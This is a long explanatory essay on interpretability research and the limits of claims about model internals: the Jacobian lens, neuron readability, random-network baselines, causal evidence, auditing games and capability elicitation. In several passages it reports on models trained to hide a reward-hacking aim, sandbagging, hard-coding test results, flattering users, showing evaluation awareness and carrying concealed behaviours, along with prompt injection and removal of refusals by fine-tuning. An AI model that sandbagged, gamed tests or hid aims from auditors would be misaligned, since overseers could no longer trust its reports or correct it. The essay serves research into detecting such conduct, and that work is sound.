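### Putting activations into words

Researchers also use another family of methods to try to translate activations directly into language. Patchscopes, one of several such methods that Barez and colleagues cover, uses the model itself to do the translation. A researcher copies an activation from one run into a second run, with a prompt designed to make the model put the content at that position into words. LatentQA goes further by training a language model to answer questions about activations.

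Researchers can apply these methods to any activation, so in principle the methods cover everything. But a translator that always produces a fluent answer will do so even when the answer is unfounded, and it takes separate tests to tell which answers are reliable.

The oldest and simplest method of this kind is the logit lens. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table W converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from the high scores. With the logit lens, a researcher applies W to the residual stream partway through the model. This works well near the last layer but less well in earlier layers, where the model has not yet put the numbers into the form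 that W fits.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers corrected for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their Jacobian lens ranks the words an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

Imagine changing one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ very slightly. The numbers at the final layer will all shift a little in response, both at that token and at every later one. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The table for a single prompt mixes up two things, the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and whatever it happens to be doing with the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts, and over all pairs of an earlier position t and the same or a later position t′:

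J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one table for each layer, which they compute once and keep. To read an activation h_ℓ, they calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying the activation by J_ℓ estimates what it would become by the final layer in an average context. The norm step then rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives the list of words. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens.

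As a toy example, suppose the activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the rows of J are (0.5, 0) and (1, 3). Then Jh = (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1, 1 × 2 + 3 × 1) = (1, 5). If W makes the first number the score for "painting" and the second the score for "orange", softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 2% and 98% (leaving out the rescaling), so "orange" tops the list.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, although neither the sentence nor the output was about fruit. When the side task was to calculate 3² − 2, "nine" appeared at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In other tests, the lens picked up a bug in code the model was reading, the function of a protein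 from its raw sequence, and a prompt injection (an instruction an attacker hides in material such as a web page).

Reading a word off an activation doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", which the lens had already shown. After the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". In a larger series of swaps across fourteen categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

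The researchers then split each concept's full representation into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The captured part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it alone still moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. The lens therefore captures a small part of the activation, but that part strongly affects what the model can report.

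Some readouts bear directly on safety. In tests of the model's conduct, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens when nothing like them appeared in the output. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens too, a sign of evaluation awareness, and suppressing the directions for those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

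The most ambitious experiment used the lens to guide training. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations without any interruption, although nobody had trained that behaviour directly. Words like "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. This explains one kind of behaviour at the highest grade, because the researchers predicted from the mechanism what a change would do, made the change and got roughly what they wanted.

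The lens also has specific limits. Each direction in it stands for a single token, but many important concepts need several words (the researchers have extensions for some of these). Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret, and in the last few layers the lens shows little except the next word. No more than about 25 words are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens reads. When researchers suppress that space, the model still produces fluent text and processes its input, but it does worse at more complex reasoning.

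A test with verb tenses shows why this matters for public claims. Researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. It chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model directly when the events took place. The model had used the information both times, but it showed up in the lens only when the task was to name it. So a developer that finds "secretly" in the lens has learned something worth following up, but one that looks for it and finds nothing has learned less, because the model may still be using the concept.

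### Are neurons already readable?

Autoencoders and related methods rest on the belief that a model's neurons are too tangled to study. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, helped create this belief. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In October 2026, he argued against the belief in a 26,000-word essay.

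Cammarata now thinks researchers misread an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and that it was detecting a V shape the two have in common. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he finds that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

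The numbers for language models come from audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that Cammarata calls preliminary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the audits count these two poles separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and nobody yet understands the other 2–4% or so. In 2023, by contrast, an Anthropic study of a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

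He attributes much of the remaining mess to neurons that develop by adding new patterns related to ones they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata says the 90% figure is rough. It depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of a neuron's weak activations one considers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool attributed unrelated functions to the same neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat". Cammarata removed the score from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

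Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) contains the objection that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly.

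A neuron is "readable" in a weak sense if a person can say what makes it fire. A network is readable in a stronger sense if a person can follow how its neurons together arrive at an answer. The audit is evidence only for the weaker sense. Similarly, someone who can look up 90% of the words in a Hungarian contract may still not understand what it requires. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, in addition to larger groups. Cammarata says that how much these combinations matter is still an open question, and that what he is reporting is not a full solution. His 90% is higher than Hilton's 0.01% mostly because it refers to labelling a model's parts, while Hilton's figure refers to explaining how the model works.

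### What the follow-up studies found

In Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. For every token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its prediction at each token depends mostly on a small minority of those neurons.

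AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, and a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on a random passage. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted values guessed from its description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. These results show prediction, the middle grade of understanding, and are stronger evidence than the October audit. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

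The results above came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Quoting only the percentage can therefore make a larger model look cleaner when a person would have far more neurons to examine.

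Evidence for using neurons also comes from outside Goodfire. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, so a small number of neurons is enough. They then traced circuits directly from neuron to neuron. Researchers who work this way don't have to train a substitute model first, so they needn't worry that they are studying the substitute's quirks.

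Other researchers still start from the opposite premise. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental difficulty that individual neurons respond to several distinct concepts, and presents a system of AI agents for describing such neurons. Part of this disagreement may come from whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on mentions of John the Evangelist. These inputs have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

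Even if a model's neurons were easy to interpret, the whole model would not necessarily be. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition among the neurons would create too much noise, but that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons while the information passed between them remains hard to interpret.

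For public claims, the most important reply is that a good description of what a neuron does on ordinary text is only indirect evidence about unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Those are the hard cases, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people took up this research largely to find out about harmful behaviour before it happens. Nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the results carry over to models with unpublished architectures.

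Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with the start-up, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata was retracting one of his own discoveries, and other researchers can check the results because the models are open.

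### Why DeepMind's team changed its aims

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where it had an advantage over other researchers, and measure its progress by experiment.

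One reason was a disappointing result with autoencoders, which were supposed to reveal a model's real concepts. Earlier in 2025 the team had tested whether autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Ordinary probes, which are easy to code, did better.

The other reason is that progress is hard to measure. A researcher who has explained a tenth of a model can't easily tell whether the explanation is right, or whether the rest contains the part that matters. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda argued for proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for an important safety problem and have a result researchers can check. If a method finds a secret that researchers have planted in a model, it works at least on that task, whether or not anyone understands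 the rest of the model.

Gao replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending the goal of full understanding. He argues that understanding a mechanism is most valuable when behaviour alone cannot answer the question, such as whether a well-behaved model is honest or waiting for a chance to misbehave. He also thinks the research is progressing, for instance through models trained with most of their weights at zero so that their circuits are simpler. Cammarata's essay is in effect a second reply, because if neurons can be understood as they are, full understanding is much closer than the DeepMind team thought.

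Later results partly support both sides. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety work. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as the DeepMind team had found with autoencoders. But steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. Being able to read a model's parts helps in finding something nobody had thought of, though a classifier is better when the researcher already knows what to look for.

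Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and the ambitious programmes as two of six orientations in the field, each with its own trade-offs. Their survey considers whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they answer cautiously. Tests of behaviour are not robust against the more sophisticated failures, such as a model that deceives its trainers, so other evidence would be valuable. But it is not clear that present methods for studying internals are good enough to supply it. Capabilities have grown faster than the means of explaining them, and they warn that this "interpretability gap" risks widening as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations among the dangers of the research.

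The survey's introduction opens by stating flatly that "we do not understand how they work", though more than a hundred pages of findings follow. The abstract's wording, "without fully understanding", is safer but less informative.

### Which statements the evidence permits

As of the end of 2026, researchers can detect chosen concepts in a model's activations, list words it is disposed to produce but has not produced, and trace some answers back through their intermediate steps. In several cases, they have changed a model's answer or habit as intended by changing its internals. The claim that "nobody can see inside these models" therefore understates what researchers can do.

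A developer using the Jacobian lens could say something like "In the middle and later layers, we can list single words that the model is disposed to produce, and swapping them often changes its answer." It would also have to say that these words account for at most a tenth of the activations' variance. "We can read our model's thoughts" is an overclaim, and the developer should not claim that a thought was absent just because the lens did not show it.

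Goodfire's researchers estimated in October 2026, from preliminary audits of one open model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Anyone quoting this figure should give the date and say that it refers to neuron poles. It would be false to say that researchers understand 90% of a model, and Cammarata doesn't claim that. The 0.01% figure is an expert's judgement about how much remains to be done, so writers should attribute it to Hilton and not present it as a measurement.

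"We do not understand how our models work" is still fair as a claim about explaining most answers from internals, but it is more useful when the writer also names something researchers can explain. What a developer can claim also depends on which models have been studied. The published results on the lens concern Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a few of its relatives, and most of the work on neurons concerns open models such as Qwen. Unless a developer has used the same methods on its newest model and can report what it found, it can only say that they worked on other models.

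## Checking whether an explanation of internals is correct

A developer that has used one of these methods on its newest model still has to check whether the explanation is right. Feature labels and lists of words look convincing partly because a person or another language model chose the wording, and both can find a plausible meaning in almost anything. Researchers should therefore run the method on an untrained network, where it should find nothing. They should also check whether changing the supposed mechanism changes the behaviour as they predicted, test the finding on new inputs, and look for a different explanation that fits the evidence just as well.

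### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional scenes. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 spots with no real effect will pass by chance.

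*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns of activation still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of the weak correlations, but a good probe score can survive the correction. Even in a random network, the word "awful" produces different numbers from the word "wonderful", and some of that difference remains after the random layers have scrambled it. The probe picks up information that was in the sentence all along. So the fair comparison is with random networks, and guessing is too low a bar. Researchers build B random copies of the network, run the same method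 on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison takes little compute because the copies need no training, and 20 copies are enough for p to fall as low as 1/21, just under the threshold.

The researchers tried this on three well-known kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed that test only at the middle layers. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small model, could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and they passed at the later layers, so the model had learned something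 about where places are. But the vectors that the model starts from, before any layer has processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. A developer that compared its probe only with guessing would have attributed the probe's entire performance to the layers.

### Features in networks that learned nothing

Explanations of sparse autoencoder features can also score similarly on trained and random models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to identify where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.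 Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the input carried no consistent information about the text.

Features in the random networks mostly responded to a single token or a handful of tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference because a description can be accurate even when the feature is as simple as "fires on the word Tuesday".

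In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. About 20 features were active at a time, and some appeared often while others appeared very rarely. Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. The best recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Those three therefore missed nearly all the rare features, which a safety team would most like to find. These results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong features.

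They then used real language models, where nobody knows the true features, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose key parts stayed at or near random values throughout training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting chosen concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

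None of this proves that a trained model's features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues accept that some clearly come from what the model learned. But a large number of features, or a high average score for their descriptions, is weak evidence of understanding unless the score for a random baseline is reported with it.

### What follows from changing a mechanism

A probe or a feature label is evidence that a pattern of activations correlates with something. To show that the pattern has any effect, researchers have to change it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals to sort such evidence, with a model that refuses harmful requests as their example. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different.

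| What researchers have established | What they may say | What they may not say yet |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. | Refusal can be read from this layer. | This layer decides whether to refuse. |
| Changing the pattern makes refusals more or less common. | Changing it affects refusal under the conditions tested. | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold against new tricks. |
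| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. | The change would have worked in that case. | It would work for other requests. |

The claim in the bottom row is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to say exactly what else in the model stays fixed. It is also the claim people usually want after an accident.

The middle row is easy to misinterpret. If researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and the model becomes more polite, they have found a way to make it polite, but they haven't shown that the model uses that pattern when it is polite without intervention. The pattern might combine politeness with several other things, or it might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Comparing the effect with that of another change of the same size helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have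 done the same. Anthropic's researchers made such a comparison in their swaps with the Jacobian lens.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their findings. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the evidence for each with the rung its language suggested. Readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence. Typical problems were wording a probe result as if the model used the information, and calling "a circuit" "the circuit" after a successful intervention. The study judged wording mostly by its verbs, and Joshi and colleagues blame a young field's loose vocabulary rather than bad experiments. Specialists know how to discount "encodes" in a paper, but a journalist or a minister doesn't, so a press release that copies the verb may overclaim even where the paper did not.

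### A component that passes until it moves

An explanation can pass an intervention test on the prompts researchers used to find it and still fail on other prompts. Quirke (2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The clearest case concerns Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and questions that involve adding or subtracting clock times. Switching off five chosen heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most about 1.6 for any other type of question. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the question reversed 82% of the effect. On this evidence, many researchers would have been ready to write that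 the head specifies which calculation to do.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the head carried an instruction to add, this should have made the sum more likely, and the sum did become about 3.4 times as likely. That result alone would have seemed to confirm the explanation, but copying the activation from another subtraction question made the sum about 3.8 times as likely. The answer moved because the head carried something general about the prompt, not because it carried an instruction to add.

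Across three models, Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that mattered to the behaviour, contained readable information and could repair the damage in the same prompt. None of them carried its supposed calculation cleanly into another prompt.

The transfer test might be too weak to detect such an instruction, so Quirke doesn't conclude that none exists in these models. As a check, Quirke took a state that other researchers had shown to be reusable and added it to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for something else, the same state had no effect. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. A developer in this position could say that the head matters for questions about clock times, but not that the head is how the model adds them.

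### When two explanations fit

Sometimes two different explanations both pass every test that researchers have run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X.

One researcher switches off unit B, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes that the mechanism is B. Both experiments are correct, and the two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't settle the matter. A better experiment is to force each unit to be 1 while X is 0. Forcing A to be 1 makes the output 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters. The remaining explanation is that both units matter.

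Large networks have many such spare routes, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will tell them apart. Further experiments can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly and cannot increase it, but several may remain. In that case, researchers can accurately report only that either route is enough, or that the evidence fits a whole family of circuits.

### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five dimensions, because researchers now tend to pick whichever measure suits their method and often apply it to hand-chosen examples.

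| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores for a model's parts match the real effects of changing them? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing those parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random start, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt? | Agreement between repeated runs |
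| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Effects of removing them, of keeping only them, and of changing them on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

To see how the causal measures work, suppose the imaginary legal model invents a court case in 3 of 100 answers, and in 1 of 100 after the developer suppresses a certain pattern. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears, 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Suppose suppressing the pattern also removes 4 correct citations per 100 answers. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours measured, 2/(2 + 4), or about 0.33. The pattern has more to do with citing cases than with inventing them, so the developer would be overclaiming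 if it said it had found the cause of invented cases.

The small network with two routes is a good reason to report more than one score. Unit A scores a perfect 1 for sufficiency, because the network works with A alone, and 0 for necessity, because it works equally well without A. A team that published only the sufficiency score would appear to have found the mechanism.

Barez and colleagues concede that other formulas might work as well, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring everything may cost too much in large studies. Tests with people are particularly slow and expensive. A developer therefore can't say that an explanation has "passed" the way a car passes a crash test, but it can publish every result it has on the five measures, including the poor ones, and say which measures it left out.

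### Auditing games

All these tests start from an existing explanation, but a safety team usually doesn't have one and wants to know whether something is wrong with a model. To measure how well people do at this, researchers play auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, four teams looked for a flaw in a model. The flaw was a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training in ways the developers didn't intend. The model had also been trained to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and one flaw.

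*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game later that year, run at the UK AI Security Institute, about sandbagging, which is performing below one's real ability on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. A blue team of the same size spent 160 person-hours examining them, using test transcripts, varied prompts and probes for deception. It classified one of the five correctly, while random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three of the others as sandbagging.

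The probes did point to a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team couldn't tell which readings to trust. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. This made sandbagging easier to remove than to prove, and the team still classified only two of five models correctly.

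Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was correct.

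The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and didn't use the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

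In some failures, the tool gave the agent a fair clue, but the agent did not follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. More capable agents may make better use of such clues than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the success rates are a poor guide to what an auditor could do now.

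### Planted flaws and natural ones

A success rate from these games estimates the chance of finding whatever is wrong with a real model only if real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. Software testers have long relied on a similar assumption to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose they plant 20 bugs, and reviewers who don't know about them find 15, along with 6 bugs that nobody planted. If the reviewers also caught three-quarters of the natural bugs, the program had about 8 of those, and about 2 remain.

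There are reasons to doubt this for AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief, narrow extra training, which changes a small part of the model's internals in ways researchers can often read. A flaw that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread much more thinly through the internals. The agent also knew there was a planted behaviour to find, whereas people auditing a new model don't know whether it has a flaw and can't check their findings against a known answer.

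Natural flaws could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained models directly to sandbag, whereas a model that came to sandbag on its own might reason about it in text an auditor could read. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out. Auditing games are good for comparing tools and showing that a method fails, but they provide much weaker support for public claims that a method would have caught a real problem.

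### Proving that something is absent

Developers would most like to claim that they have looked inside their model and there is no deception there. Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to support such a claim with high confidence. Researchers can find a deceptive mechanism, but if they find none, they may have missed one. It is also unclear whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or whether they would need to understand 99.99%. Current methods always reconstruct a model's activations with some error, and a deceptive mechanism might be in the part they leave out.

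One reply is that somebody who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. Nanda conceded that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers use today. He still worried that a reconstruction could include things nobody had understood, and that thousands of small rules, each sensible on its own, might combine in ways nobody expected.

A failed search is still worth something, and how much depends on the search. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden aim, and uses a method that would find it three times in four and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance drops to

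(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7%

If a method finds flaws only 22% of the time, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated probability of a flaw only to about 8%, so the auditor has learned very little. This estimate also relies on a success rate measured on planted flaws. A developer that writes "we found no deceptive mechanism" should at least say how often the same search finds one that someone has planted.

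Nanda no longer believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he did not recommend abandoning it. Behavioural tests can't prove the absence of deception either, and a method that fails for different reasons is useful alongside them. He was also unsure how far his pessimism would hold once many advanced AI systems were doing the research.

Some people are sceptical of interpretability more generally, arguing that it can't work at all or that it doesn't matter. Potts (2025) replies to several such arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He rejects the claim that neural networks are too complex to explain, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built and ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. He also disputes the claim that the research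 never improves anything, giving examples such as the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

The comparison with biology is a fair reason to keep trying, though the history of aspirin gives little hope of quick success.

Potts concedes the most on safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering and agreeing with users far too much. People noticed this from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, studies of the model's internals did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it, and Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. Anthropic's later experiment with the Jacobian lens comes closer to one, although it improved a model's behaviour in tests rather than fixing a fault in a product already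 in use. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would in the near term rely mostly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave, with studies of its activations to support them.

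## Judging claims about what a model can do

Nearly all evidence about capabilities comes from evaluations, where people learn more from a success than from a failure. A model that translates a contract correctly can translate that contract, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have refused, or the tester may have worded the request badly, withheld a dictionary or stopped the model too early.

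A test score shows that a model can do at least that well, provided its successes were real. The score may be too high if the model's training data contained the answers or the grader accepted wrong ones.

"It cannot do X" is a much stronger claim than "it did not do X in our test" because it covers every way of asking, including ways nobody has tried. To support it, testers need to show that they tried hard to get the model to succeed and that trying harder had stopped helping. It also helps if they can say what the model lacks. Without such evidence, "it cannot do X" is an overclaim, even though it plays down the model's ability, because the speaker claims to know a limit that nobody has established.

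### What moves a score

Researchers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". Much of it goes into the software around the model. A scaffold, for example, is a program that gives a model tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and helps it split a long job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how government testers spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. Without changing the model itself, they refined its standing instructions and gave it more tools, and its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

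With the new scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. Tokens cost money, so testers normally limit how many the model can use, and that limit partly determines the score. A developer that reports a low score should also report how the score changed as the limit was raised. If the score was still rising at the highest limit, the testers had not found the best score the model could reach.

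Safety training can also lower scores. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1's dangerous biology capabilities in 2026, the model's refusals made it look less capable than it was. The company took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful answers. Even that version occasionally refused. Using it was sensible because the tests are meant to measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, but it means some of the published scores belong to a slightly different model from the one Anthropic released.

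Fine-tuning (further training) can reveal abilities that prompting does not, as it did for the sandbagging models in the UK auditing game. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove its refusals cheaply. A developer that publishes a model's weights and says the model cannot do X is therefore also predicting what other people will manage to do with it later.

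### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

for p = 0.02 and n = 100. "It fails 98% of the time" and "it succeeds in 87% of runs of a hundred attempts" are both true of this model. A tester who made only ten attempts would see no success about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and might well report that the model cannot do the task. The UK institute normally repeats each task ten times, which is enough to estimate a typical success rate but too few to exclude an ability this rare.

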